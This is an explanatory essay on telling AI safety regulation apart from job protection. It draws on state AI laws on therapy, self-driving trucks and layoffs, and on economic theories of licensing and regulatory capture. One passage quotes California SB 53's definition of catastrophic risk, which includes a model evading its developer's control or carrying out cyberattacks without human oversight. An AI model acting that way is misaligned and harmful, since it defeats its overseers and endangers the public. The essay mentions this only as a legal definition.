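# Telling risk regulation apart from job protection in AI legislation

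## What AI laws restrict, and why their purpose is hard to read

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) keep a person in charge of work that a machine could take over. These laws can serve the public, the people who do the work, or both. In August 2025, for example, Illinois banned the use of AI to make decisions in therapy. The state's licensing agency, IDFPR, announced in *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) that the law would shield patients from unqualified AI products "while also protecting the jobs" of the state's thousands of mental health professionals.

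State legislatures in the US had more than 1,500 AI bills before them in 2026, after 150 became law in 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), an AI policy commentary from Hyperdimensional, describes the typical 2025 bill as harmless, the kind that sets up a study committee, and finds far more bills with real force in 2026. Some of these deal with occupational licensing, which requires a person to hold government permission to do a given job legally.

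### Four types of law

Frontier safety laws put duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 of 2025, for example, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Human-presence rules require a person to be present while a machine does the work. Colorado's legislature passed a bill in May 2026 requiring a licensed driver in the cab of every self-driving heavy truck, but the governor vetoed it (The Colorado Sun, 2026).

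Other laws create reserved tasks, which only licensed people, or only humans, may perform. Therapy is now one in Illinois. The fourth type is the employment rule, which governs how employers treat their staff when they bring in AI. SB 951, a California law of September 2026, requires employers to disclose AI's part in a mass layoff when they give advance notice, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

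These types differ in how much work they keep for people. A human-presence rule requires a person to be there, and reserving a task requires someone with the right licence to do it. A duty to publish a safety plan doesn't guarantee work for any existing trade. A layoff notice gives workers warning but doesn't prevent the employer from going ahead with the layoffs.

Risk regulation consists of rules meant to reduce the chance or severity of harm to the public, from a wrong diagnosis to a mass-casualty event. Job protection consists of rules meant to keep particular workers employed or preserve their pay, whatever the effect on safety. It usually benefits incumbent workers, the people who already do the work that a new technology or new entrants could take over. Both terms are defined by a rule's purpose, and one law can serve both purposes.

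A law's type does not settle its purpose either, because an employment rule can have purposes other than job protection. The official reasoning behind SB 951, for example, was partly about information. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), an analysis for legislators, opens with the complaint that policymakers lack reliable data on when, where and how AI contributes to layoffs.

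How a legislature drafts a restriction matters as much as its type. A performance standard sets the required safety result and leaves the means open. Colorado's existing statute on automated driving comes close to this. It lets anyone use an automated system that can comply with every state and federal law applying to the function it performs, as the text of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1286* (2026) shows. That bill, which was vetoed, would have also required a human driver, however well the system drove.

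An exit condition is a clause that lifts a restriction once someone has shown a stated level of safety. The Colorado bill instead set the rule to expire in September 2031 and required a report from the State Patrol the year before. The State Patrol could have recommended ending the rule in that report, but the bill named no safety record that would have ended it.

### Why stated purposes reveal little

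A union worried about its members' jobs and a road safety group worried about crashes may ask for the same bill. Both have reason to want a preamble about safety, because safety appeals to people who have no stake in the jobs. The preamble would then be the same whichever group had more influence.

Colorado's truck bill is an extreme case. It ends with a stock declaration that it is necessary for the "immediate preservation of the public peace, health, or safety". *Safety Clauses and Act-Subject-to-Petition Clauses*, by the legislature's own lawyers at the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services, explains that this declaration stops citizens from petitioning for a referendum on a new act and lets the act take effect sooner. Courts will not review whether the declaration is true. In 1913 the state's Supreme Court told the Senate that the legislature could attach the declaration to a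 bill setting an eight-hour day for miners, and the legislature did so.

After Colorado voters rejected a tax increase on margarine in 1932, legislators routinely put the declaration of urgency in all their bills for many years, according to Pelegrin's *The Power of the People*. Taken at face value, those declarations would mean that nearly everything Colorado enacted in that period was an urgent matter of public safety.

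Longer statements of purpose are more informative, but they also use the word "safety" broadly. In September 2026, the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presented several new laws as part of an "AI safety framework". The laws covered layoff notices, banned surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms, and required gene synthesis companies to check who their customers are. Only the gene synthesis requirement concerns a danger to the general public.

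Asking legislators about their motives would not make a law's purpose clear, since one person can sincerely want both to reduce risk and to protect jobs. Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, who sponsored a Californian bill on driverless trucks, wanted the legislature to help decide when the trucks are safe and also when there is "a REAL plan for our trucking workers", according to a press release from the Teamsters (2024), the union that represents many American truck drivers. "The purpose of the law" is also shorthand for the motives of many people, since a bill needs a majority in each chamber. Some members of that majority may fear accidents, while others may owe a favour to a union or follow opinion in their district.

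So observers often look at who lobbied. An opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *Embracing the future*, cites the Teamsters' national campaign for human drivers as proof that the "deeper purpose" of the truck bills is to protect incumbent jobs. People who would profit from a rule do have a reason to overstate the danger it addresses, but who lobbied is a weak general test of a law's purpose. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that the Service Employees International Union supported SB 53, but the bill reserves no task for that union's members or anyone else.

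Knowing why someone supported a rule doesn't settle whether the rule improves safety. A driver who backs a human-presence rule purely to keep a salary will still be in the cab and may brake in time. Legislators who sincerely fear accidents and have no interest in protecting jobs can still make the roads more dangerous if they keep out a machine that would have driven better than people.

### Motive, text and effect

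Disputes about these laws tend to conflate three questions: why people proposed the rule, what its text requires, and what it does once in force. Each needs different evidence. Speeches, lobbying records and the drafting history are evidence of motive. Anyone can read the text to see what it requires. The effect takes longest to learn, because it requires comparing what happened under the rule with what would have happened without it.

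The record on the motive for the Illinois law is mixed. *Illinois Becomes First State to Ban AI Therapists* reports that Bob Morgan, the legislator who sponsored it, pointed to real-world dangers to patients. The licensing agency added an argument about jobs.

According to Morgan's summary, the text lets only licensed human professionals provide counselling. It allows AI for scheduling and billing, but forbids these professionals to let AI make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. This limit on therapists' own use of AI is consistent with either risk regulation or job protection. It restricts the incumbents, which suggests risk regulation. But therapists worried about their jobs might also want it, because it would stop a clinic from putting one therapist in charge of many chatbots.

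The law's effect depends largely on what people do when they can no longer use an AI therapist. Some may see a human therapist, while others may confide in a general-purpose chatbot or get no help. We can't learn how many will do each from the sponsor's statements or the statute.

Arguments go wrong when people treat evidence of a law's purpose as evidence of its effect, or the reverse. A bill drafted by a union may still prevent accidents, and accidents may fall after a law passes even if its sponsors did not care about them.

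### Catastrophic risk, ordinary risk and job loss

"Safety" also covers dangers of very different sizes. SB 53 defines the largest kind. In the copy held by AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive of AI legislation, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must have done at least one of these things:

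- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Ordinary safety risks, such as a truck crash, a missed tumour or bad advice to a depressed patient, harm one person or a few at a time. Together they can cause more deaths than a catastrophe, but a thousand deaths in a thousand separate crashes would fall outside California's definition because no single incident reaches the threshold.

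A law's purpose is read differently depending on whether it addresses ordinary or catastrophic risks. Ordinary risks mostly arise in work that people already do for a living, so a rule that restricts AI there also helps those workers, and either safety or job protection could explain it. These risks also recur, which lets researchers compare AI's record with the human one. With catastrophic risks, it is harder to find an incumbent who gains. For example, requiring developers to assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon does not help any trade keep its customers. But evidence is scarcer, since there is no accident rate for an event that has not yet happened.

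Job loss fits neither category, but it appears on lists of AI risks in its own right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, places labour market impacts among "systemic risks", in the same chapter as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Their inclusion does not imply a particular remedy, because the report makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026*.

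*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) goes further and argues that harm to work should be a central concern of AI safety. It urges workers to lobby on AI policy, partly to counter the influence of AI companies, which it treats as a form of regulatory capture, where an industry gains influence over the rules meant to bind it. Critics of the truck and therapy laws make a similar accusation against the workers.

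Many legislators openly voice worry about AI's effect on jobs. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, found that job displacement and income insecurity made up 53.1% of what parliamentarians said about AI as a threat to work. Loss of control over workplace conditions came second, at 19.5%. Because the study concerns debate about work, it does not compare legislators' worry about jobs with their worry about crashes or bioweapons.

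It is reasonable to call mass unemployment a risk, because it would hurt many people and no single worker or firm could prevent it. But unlike a crash, which happens when the machine fails, job loss happens when the machine works well. A performance standard that made self-driving trucks safer would, if anything, speed up the replacement of drivers. A law can therefore count as a response to "AI risk" solely because of its effect on employment, without any claim that the machine is dangerous, even though such a law is job protection under the definitions above.

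### What each kind of mistake costs

People can misjudge these laws in two ways. One is to dismiss a real safety rule as protectionism, which allows harm that the rule would have prevented. When Illinois passed its therapy law, the Consumer Federation of America, in *Illinois Passes Commonsense Controls on Use of AI in Mental Health Care* (2025), pointed to continuing stories of "AI Therapists" that recommended drug use and self-harm. If such advice is common, and a legislature rejects a similar law because therapists also profit from it, patients will be harmed.

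The opposite mistake is to accept a rule that protects jobs as a safety measure. This harms people who go without a service, pay more for it, or face a danger that the new technology would have reduced. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*, another opinion piece, calls the therapy laws of Illinois and Nevada "classic professional-licensing moats". It argues that they shelter existing therapists and harm poorer people who would rather get help from a chatbot than get none. It also warns that the laws may discourage useful tools for screening and crisis referral.

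Restricting driverless vehicles could prevent them from saving lives. The Reason Foundation's testimony against the Colorado bill, *Colorado House Bill 26-1286 would effectively ban driverless commercial trucks*, cites a comparison by the robotaxi company Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo's system had 92% fewer bodily injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims than human drivers. Waymo had an interest in the result, and its robotaxis are not heavy trucks, so the figures give an idea of the harm that delay might cause but don't measure it for the vehicles in the bill.

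The second mistake is easier to overlook. A patient harmed by a chatbot can be identified and may have a lawyer, but when someone never gets help, or dies in a crash that a better automated driver would have avoided, people seldom trace the loss to a statute.

Either mistake can be the worse one. A rule that has a one-in-ten chance of preventing some harm, and imposes its burden either way, is worth having if the harm is more than ten times as large as the burden. A frontier safety law can be worth having even if it is unlikely to work, because the harm it addresses is so large and may be irreversible. A reserved task that raises the price of ordinary advice needs a much better chance of working. In both cases, the sponsors' motives matter to this calculation only as evidence of whether the rule will work.

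## The case that restricting AI at work protects the public

The public-interest view holds that rules about who or what may do a job exist to protect people from dangers that buyers and markets cannot handle. The strongest form of this view starts from the fact that people often can't tell good work from bad before they pay for it, and it doesn't depend on legislators or unions having good intentions.

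### Hidden quality

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) explained that owners of used cars learn over time whether their cars are good, but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, which leaves mostly bad cars on the market.

Trade can stop entirely. In one of Akerlof's examples, car quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers value a car of that quality at three-quarters of p, which is less than the price, so no cars are sold.

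The same can happen with a service such as therapy. Suppose a good course of therapy is worth 100 to the client and costs 70 to provide, a bad one is worth 20 and costs 10, and half of all therapists are good. Clients who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, 60. Good therapists can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave. Clients then expect bad therapy and pay at most 20, which is enough for bad therapists to stay.

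If there are 100 therapists with one client each, this market provides 50 bad courses, each worth 10 more than it costs, for a total gain of 500. If the state then introduces a licence that only good therapists can get, clients will pay a licensed therapist up to 100, so the good therapists return. They provide 50 courses, each worth 30 more than it costs, for a gain of 1,500.

The licence loses its value if clients can judge quality for themselves. Good and bad therapists would then charge different prices and all stay in business, and the total gain would be 2,000. A licence would only remove the cheap option that some clients had knowingly chosen.

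| Total gain | No licence | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Clients can't judge quality | 500 | 1,500 |
| Clients can judge quality | 2,000 | 1,500 |

These figures assume that the licence is free. If training and fees add more than 20 to the cost of each good course, the licence does more harm than good even when quality is hidden. If more than five in eight therapists were good, clients would pay more than 70 for an unknown therapist, and the good ones would stay even without a licence.

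Jonathan Berk, an economist who has studied licensing, makes a related objection in a 2018 article from Stanford's Graduate School of Business. He argues that prices already fall to reflect the presence of charlatans, and that forcing them out reduces competition and raises prices. This is a good objection when competent sellers can stay in business at the lower price, but in the example above they can't.

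Leland showed in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979) that quality tends to fall when buyers can't judge it, in markets generally and not just for used cars. A minimum standard can make people better off, though it is generally not the best possible remedy. According to the blog Healthcare Economist's summary of the model, a standard helps most when buyers care a lot about quality, demand doesn't fall much as prices rise, and better work costs little extra to provide. Medicine probably meets the first two conditions but not the third. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that the problem is general but found that a minimum standard may or may not help, so hidden quality alone is not enough to justify a licence.

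Licences usually require training, which doesn't guarantee good work. In *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, Shapiro (1986) argued that requiring training might still help because it makes good work easier, so professionals have less reason to cut corners when clients won't notice. Shapiro found that the requirement can raise total welfare if clients can't observe how much training someone has. If they can, it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Even when a licence helps overall, it tends to benefit clients who value quality highly and harm those who would have preferred something cheaper.

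AI therapy fits this model in some ways. A chatbot's replies can be fluent whether or not the advice is sound, and a client in distress is poorly placed to judge. But a chatbot is easier to test than a therapist, because a regulator can run the same system through thousands of cases and publish the results. If clients could rely on such tests, quality would no longer be hidden, and a label might protect them as well as a ban would.

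Labels don't help people who never bought the service. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2022), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, give the example of an incompetent plumber who contaminates the public water supply. Self-driving trucks raise the same problem, since a freight company may know exactly how dangerous its trucks are while other drivers bear much of the risk. This is a strong argument for regulating the trucks, but it supports a performance standard at least as well as a rule requiring a human driver.

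### Hazards that workers notice first

Managers and regulators can also miss bad quality that workers notice, because an inspector visits occasionally while a worker may watch the machine all day. National Nurses United's *A.B. 1979* (2026), a fact sheet supporting a California hospital AI bill, reports that nurses spend extra time correcting inaccurate or incomplete AI-written patient handover notes. The union has an interest in the bill, but management could plausibly miss such errors if nurses quietly fixed them.

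Coal mining provides better evidence. In *Coal Mine Safety*, Morantz (2013) compared injuries per hour worked in union and non-union underground mines in the US from 1993 to 2010. The main analysis covered 2,635 mines, 355 of which had a union for at least part of the period, and adjusted for each mine's size, age, productivity, location and past safety record, among other things.

Union mines had 14 to 32% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures, burns and amputations, and 29 to 83% fewer deaths (95% confidence intervals). The range for deaths is wide because there were only 353 deaths.

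Union mines also reported about 35% more injuries of other kinds, including those caused by repeated movements. Morantz suspects that differences in reporting explain this. A death is hard for a company to hide, but miners without a union may not report a sore back for fear of reprisals.

The union's safety committees inspect mines themselves and accompany federal inspectors. In extreme cases they can shut down a dangerous section of a mine. These powers could explain the lower death rate, but so could differences that Morantz couldn't measure, such as miners' experience. Among 164 mines that gained or lost a union during the period, the death rate was still about 62% lower with a union, but the 10% reduction in traumatic injuries could have been due to chance. Morantz gives these mines little weight because more than half went through a major disruption around the time of the change. Studies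 of the 1970s and 1980s had found no safety benefit from unions, and in Morantz's data the reduction in traumatic injuries became clear only after 1998.

The study supports giving workers the power to inspect and to stop dangerous work, which is different from reserving tasks for them. Union mines used longwall mining, a highly mechanised method, in 31% of the three-month periods studied, compared with 4% for non-union mines. The closest equivalent for hospital AI would be a right for nurses to report and halt a faulty system. The study also gives some support to human-presence rules, since workers can't notice a hazard if they aren't there.

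### Someone to hold to account

Licensing boards can modify, suspend or revoke a professional's licence for reasons such as misconduct or incompetence, according to FindLaw, a legal reference site. This gives professionals a reason to be careful even when clients can't check their work. National Nurses United argues that this discipline doesn't apply to AI systems because they hold no licence.

Boards don't always use these powers well. Econlib, an online economics library, notes that professionals are reluctant to report their colleagues and that licensing agencies usually pursue unlicensed practitioners more zealously than they pursue bad licensees. A legislature could also make the hospital or the AI developer liable for errors, and either could usually pay more in damages than a nurse could.

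Holding someone to account protects patients only if that person could have prevented the error. If a nurse has to sign off on hundreds of AI recommendations a day with no time to check them, patients have someone to blame but are no safer.

### Caution while the failure rate is unknown

Akerlof's argument requires sellers to know more than buyers, but the developer of a new AI system may not know how often it fails either. Trade can work well in Akerlof's model when both sides are equally uncertain, so restriction needs a separate argument in this case. One is that a mistaken approval could harm many people before anyone discovers the mistake.

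Rare failures take a lot of evidence to rule out. If a chatbot handles 300 suicidal users without a disaster, its true failure rate could still be 1%, because a system with that rate would have about a one-in-twenty chance of handling 300 cases without one. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a disaster. The risk is more serious at scale because one model may repeat the same mistake with millions of users, far more people than a bad therapist sees.

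But this argument justifies a restriction only until there is enough evidence, and a total ban would prevent much of that evidence from being gathered. It therefore supports supervised trials and a condition for lifting the restriction, rather than a permanent ban.

### Do human reviewers catch AI errors?

Many rules allow AI but require a professional to check its output. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 doctors working in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

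Doctors whose first answer was right kept it 64.6% of the time when the AI was wrong. They were much less likely to keep it if they thought a source supported the AI's answer. They did so in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support, though these numbers are small.

Doctors trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. They scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who received error-free advice.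 No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. People also defer more to AI when its output is harder to check, according to another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

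To protect the public, a rule that requires a human reviewer must also produce better results than the AI would alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises several randomised trials, reports that doctors working with AI did not automatically outperform AI alone in a 2025 trial on managing patients or a 2026 trial on diagnosis.

Reviewers evidently catch some errors and miss many. The exact rates may differ in clinics, because these experiments used test cases, and in two of the experiments the researchers planted errors in a large share of the advice. Rarer errors might be harder to catch, since a reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct answers in a row may stop looking closely.

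This evidence weakens the case for relying on a professional's signature, but it doesn't support a ban on AI. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study did better with AI than without it, so banning AI advice would have caused more errors than it prevented.

### What the public-interest view predicts

If a rule exists to protect the public, its text should have most of these features:

- It covers work whose quality buyers can't judge, or work that can hurt bystanders. Elsewhere it relies on labels or published test results.
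- Any person it requires has the training, time and authority to overrule the machine.
- It restricts careless use of AI by incumbent workers as well as by newcomers.
- It allows trials and has an exit condition.
- Someone other than the protected profession sets the standard, because Leland found that a profession is likely to set it too high.

The main prediction is that total harm will fall, even after counting harm to people who can no longer get or afford the service. Higher prices are a poor test because, in Carollo and colleagues' model, they rise whether or not clients can judge quality. Average quality can also mislead, since it rises whenever a licence removes the cheap end of the market. In the therapy example, the licence raises average quality in both cases, but it increases the number of good courses, from none to 50, only when clients can't judge quality.

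If this view is right, dangerous jobs should also be the first to need a licence. Carollo and colleagues tested this on more than 200 US occupations from 1870 to 2020, and found that licensing was more common and came earlier in jobs that plausibly posed more risk to consumers. But they also found that founding a state professional association raised the probability of licensing by about 15 percentage points within five years, an increase that risk to the public does not obviously explain.

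## The case that such rules mainly protect incumbent workers

According to the capture view, rules about who may do a job exist because an organised group gains from them, which would explain the link between professional associations and licensing. The link alone doesn't prove this, since associations may form in trades where the work is becoming more complex and dangerous. But economists in the 1970s worked out how a small group could get such a rule even when everyone else loses more than the group gains.

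### How a small group beats a large one

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries and occupations generally acquire regulation for their own benefit and give politicians votes and money in return. He drew on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that compact groups organise more easily, as the economics publication ProMarket (2021) explains.

Suppose a law reserves a task for 10,000 licensed workers and raises each one's income by $5,000 a year. The law costs each of the service's 10 million buyers $6 a year, because they pay more or go without. The workers gain $50 million and the buyers lose $60 million. Nobody receives the other $10 million, which is the value of services that no longer take place. If everyone voted on this law alone, the buyers would outvote the workers by a thousand to one.

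People elect representatives who decide hundreds of issues, so they don't vote on this bill alone. A buyer might need an hour to learn about the bill, would save $6 at most if it failed, and has almost no chance of changing the result. A worker has $5,000 a year at stake. If each worker gives 1% of one year's gain, they raise $500,000 to campaign for the bill. The 10 million buyers could match that with five cents each, but collecting the money would cost far more than it raised.

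Workers face a version of the same problem, since a worker who contributes nothing still gets the $5,000. Stigler admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups overcome this problem. An association that already collects dues can do so more easily.

The argument depends on buyers hardly noticing. If the bill decides how 2,000 workers vote, one buyer in 5,000 voting the other way would cancel them out. Sam Peltzman built this into a more general model in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). Peltzman's politician seeks the largest possible majority, M, which rises with the industry's profit, π, and falls as the price, p, goes up. The politician raises the price until the votes lost to a further small increase equal the votes gained from the extra profit:

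−∂M/∂p = (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp)

At the price a monopolist would choose, dπ/dp is zero, so a slightly lower price costs the industry almost nothing and wins votes from buyers. The politician therefore stops short of what the industry wants most. The same happens in the example if buyers' opposition grows faster than their losses, because more people notice a large loss:

| Strictness of the law | Workers' votes gained | Buyers' votes lost | Net gain |
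|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Twice as strict | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Three times as strict | 6,000 | 4,500 | 1,500 |

The politician picks the middle row, although the workers would prefer the last. A moderate law with some concessions to buyers is therefore consistent with capture, which makes the theory harder to refute.

### Why groups ask for restrictions

Stigler also asked why an industry with political power doesn't simply take cash. He answered that cash attracts newcomers, whom a licence keeps out. If 10,000 workers got a $50 million subsidy and another 10,000 people joined the trade to share it, each would receive $2,500 instead of $5,000.

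Groups also seek power over substitutes for what they sell. Stigler's examples include butter producers who wanted to suppress margarine and building unions that used building codes to oppose labour-saving materials. A self-driving truck is likewise a substitute for a driver's labour.

Stigler's most detailed example is the railways, which began losing freight to trucks in the 1920s. By the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana let trucks that served one railway station carry 14,000 pounds, but trucks that served two or more could carry only 7,000. The second group competed with the railway, but serving more stations didn't make a truck do more damage to the road.

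Stigler found that states set looser limits where farmers had more trucks and where the average rail journey was longer, since trucks competed with railroads mainly for short hauls. But states also set looser limits where more of their highways had a good surface, as we would expect if legislators were worried about road damage. Interest-group pressure and concern for the roads both seem to have affected these laws.

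### Why the argument is about safety

Few people would support a request to charge every buyer $6 so that incumbents can earn more. A warning about danger wins more support, and every job produces an example or two of a customer who came to harm, as the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) points out. Such examples can also attract allies who sincerely want to prevent harm, creating a coalition with mixed motives.

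A safety purpose also helps a rule survive in court. Missouri's cosmetology board required African-style hair braiders to hold a cosmetologist's or barber's licence. According to Klein (2022), in *Occupational Licensing*, this meant at least 1,000 hours of training, costing more than $10,000 on average, in courses unrelated to braiding. When a salon owner sued, a federal appeals court upheld the rule, though it found the fit between the rule and public health "imperfect". In 2018 the legislature, apparently deciding that braiding needed only a small part of the original protection, replaced the requirement with a $20 registration, a training video of four to six hours, and inspections.

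Legislators have little reason to question a claim about safety if nobody organises against it. Licence fees fund the licensing board, so a new licence adds nothing to the state budget. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University who studies licensing, told Freakonomics Radio that legislators often see a new licence as good for both the public and the profession.

### What licensing boards do

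*Foxes at the Henhouse* (Allensworth, 2017) examined the statutes behind all 1,790 state licensing boards in the US. The law requires 1,515 of these boards (85%) to have a majority of members who are active practitioners of an occupation the board regulates. Practitioners often have even more control than this suggests, because seats for outsiders can stay empty and some boards don't let outsiders vote.

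Allensworth then spent four years studying boards in Tennessee, attending meetings and interviewing more than 180 people across 28 professions. The resulting book, *The Licensing Racket* (2025), argues that boards are too strict with people who want to enter a profession and too lenient with dangerous people already in it.

In an interview with the Institute for Justice (2025), which sues states over licensing rules, Allensworth described a board's response to a staff proposal that would have made it slightly easier to become an alcohol and drug abuse counsellor without reducing the relevant education. One objection raised at the board was that counsellors' pay might suffer, and another compared easier entry to opening a door and letting in insects. Tennessee had about 400 of these counsellors and 70,000 people with opioid use disorder. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported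 in a review of the book that the board had raised its supervised practice requirement from 1,500 hours to 6,000 over 30 years.

The board for alarm installers was ten times more likely to act on a complaint about unlicensed work than on one about poor service or safety. Although its staff urged leniency, the board fined a handyman $1,000 for installing a shop-bought camera system for a neighbour and advertising the service on a business card.

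Doctors accused of serious misconduct fared better. Even when Tennessee's medical board had evidence of sexual misconduct, it let two-thirds of the doctors keep their licences. At the first meeting Allensworth attended, a doctor who had traded drugs for sex with 11 patients got his licence back. Much of the hearing was about how to provide a chaperone without letting patients know why. Board members who had defended high entry standards on safety grounds now argued that doctors were too scarce to lose.

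Strict entry rules fit either view, because a board that cares only about patients might also demand long training. Lenient discipline is harder to explain as protection of the public. Boards have small budgets and rely on complaints, but the profession pays the fees that fund them, and Allensworth found that doctors on the board preferred to keep those fees low.

Allensworth had expected villains but met conscientious people who believed they were protecting the public. A board can be captured even when its members are honest. They trained in the same way as the colleagues they judge, and they never meet the patients who go without care because too few people could enter the profession.

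The fieldwork covers one state, and its most shocking cases may not be typical. Allensworth and a colleague also compared Tennessee with the UK, where doctors don't dominate disciplinary panels, and found that the UK panels removed doctors more often for sexual misconduct and overprescribing. This suggests that a board's make-up matters, though Allensworth warns that the two health systems are too different to be sure.

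### From human rivals to machines

Boards can also exclude rivals by widening the definition of their occupation, which the Institute for Justice's *The Power of Licensing Boards* calls "license creep". North Carolina's dental board tried to stop people who weren't dentists from whitening teeth. Its attempt led to a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that narrowed such boards' protection from antitrust law, according to the law firm Robinson Bradshaw's *When Unsuccessful Applicants Sue, Part I*.

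The same method works against software. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), Allensworth describes a programmer who sold schools and hospitals an AI system that recognised the faces of people they wanted to keep out, such as known sex offenders. Without needing any new law about AI, Tennessee's alarm board decided that this made him an unlicensed alarm installer. Getting a licence would have taken months, and he said the delay effectively shut down his business because competitors caught up.

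Allensworth sees the same conflict coming in law, where a chatbot can now draft a contract that once only a lawyer could sell. Clients might get bad advice, but lawyers could also lose income from easy work.

Incumbent workers have a stronger motive to keep out machines than to keep out other people. A person can train and get a licence, but an AI system can't get one however well it performs. Workers also have more to lose to a machine that can do the whole job. Keeping it out might be worth an entire salary to each worker, compared with perhaps $5,000 a year for keeping out human rivals.

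The opposition is also stronger. AI developers and freight companies are few, rich and well organised, and may seek favourable rules of their own. Stigler found that states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed vets later, which fits the idea that farmers, an identifiable group of customers, resisted licensing. By the same logic, a profession should find it harder to win a rule against a large AI company than against hair braiders.

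Many who apply the capture argument to AI want less licensing in general. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that licensing could slow AI adoption and keep workers who lose their jobs to AI from entering new occupations. It cites research on robots which found that looser licensing could offset more than 90% of automation's harm to workers' chances of moving up the income ladder. It would prefer to abolish licensing and leave quality to private certification. The Institute for Justice also campaigns against licensing.

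This agenda gives them a reason to focus on florists and hair braiders and say less about surgeons. Allensworth agrees with much of their criticism but would keep licences for doctors and lawyers and give full-time state officials more power over them. Her criticism of boards is therefore harder to attribute to a dislike of regulation.

### Can a self-interested rule still work?

The main reply to the capture view is that a rule can still be useful when a particular group gains from it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in an essay on Stigler, distinguish explaining a regulation from justifying it. If the law in the example also prevents $20 million worth of injuries a year, it leaves people $10 million better off overall, even if the workers wanted it only for the money. Its total benefits equal its total costs if it prevents injuries worth $1 per buyer, but buyers come out ahead only if that figure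 exceeds $6.

This reply is correct, but the workers gain $5,000 each whether the law prevents many injuries or none. They have little financial reason to make it effective, and some reason to resist the parts that would bind them, such as strict discipline. Their success in getting the law passed is therefore weak evidence that it works.

The evidence for capture as a general theory is also limited. Stigler tested whether larger and more urban occupations got licences earlier, and called the results "not robust" because more than half of the estimates were not statistically significant. In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), Posner judged the economists' version of the theory the most promising available but found significant weaknesses in its logic and the research behind it. Klein, who favours deregulation, cites a study by Law and Kim which found that early US licensing fitted the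 public-interest view better than the capture view, because scientific advances and the growth of cities had made it harder for customers to judge professionals.

### Signs of capture

If regulatory capture explains a rule, its text should protect people already in the job regardless of the risk they pose. New training requirements would exempt existing practitioners, even those who never had the training. Incumbents could use AI as they liked, but outsiders could not sell it directly to the public. The rule would have no provision for lifting the restrictions once AI had a good safety record, because a safe machine threatens jobs more than a dangerous one. Members of the protected occupation would enforce the rule.

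If a restriction mainly protects incumbents, they should push hardest for it when a machine becomes good enough to take their customers. Concern for safety should instead fade as the machine improves. Once a protective rule is in force, prices should rise, fewer people should offer the service, and injuries should fall little or not at all. Most enforcement should target unlicensed competitors, as it did at Tennessee's alarm board.

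Some of these features also have innocent explanations. Experienced workers may not need new training, and practitioners may be the only people who understand the work well enough to police it. It is much harder to explain on safety grounds why a board would punish an outsider for harmless work and let a dangerous insider keep practicing.

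## The case for protecting jobs openly

Supporters of the public-interest and capture views mostly agree that a rule needs some public benefit beyond the jobs it saves. On a third view, keeping people in work is a legitimate public aim in itself. A legislature may then restrict AI to protect jobs without claiming that AI is dangerous, just as it may set a minimum wage without claiming that badly paid workers make bad goods.

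### Livelihood, bargaining power and a say

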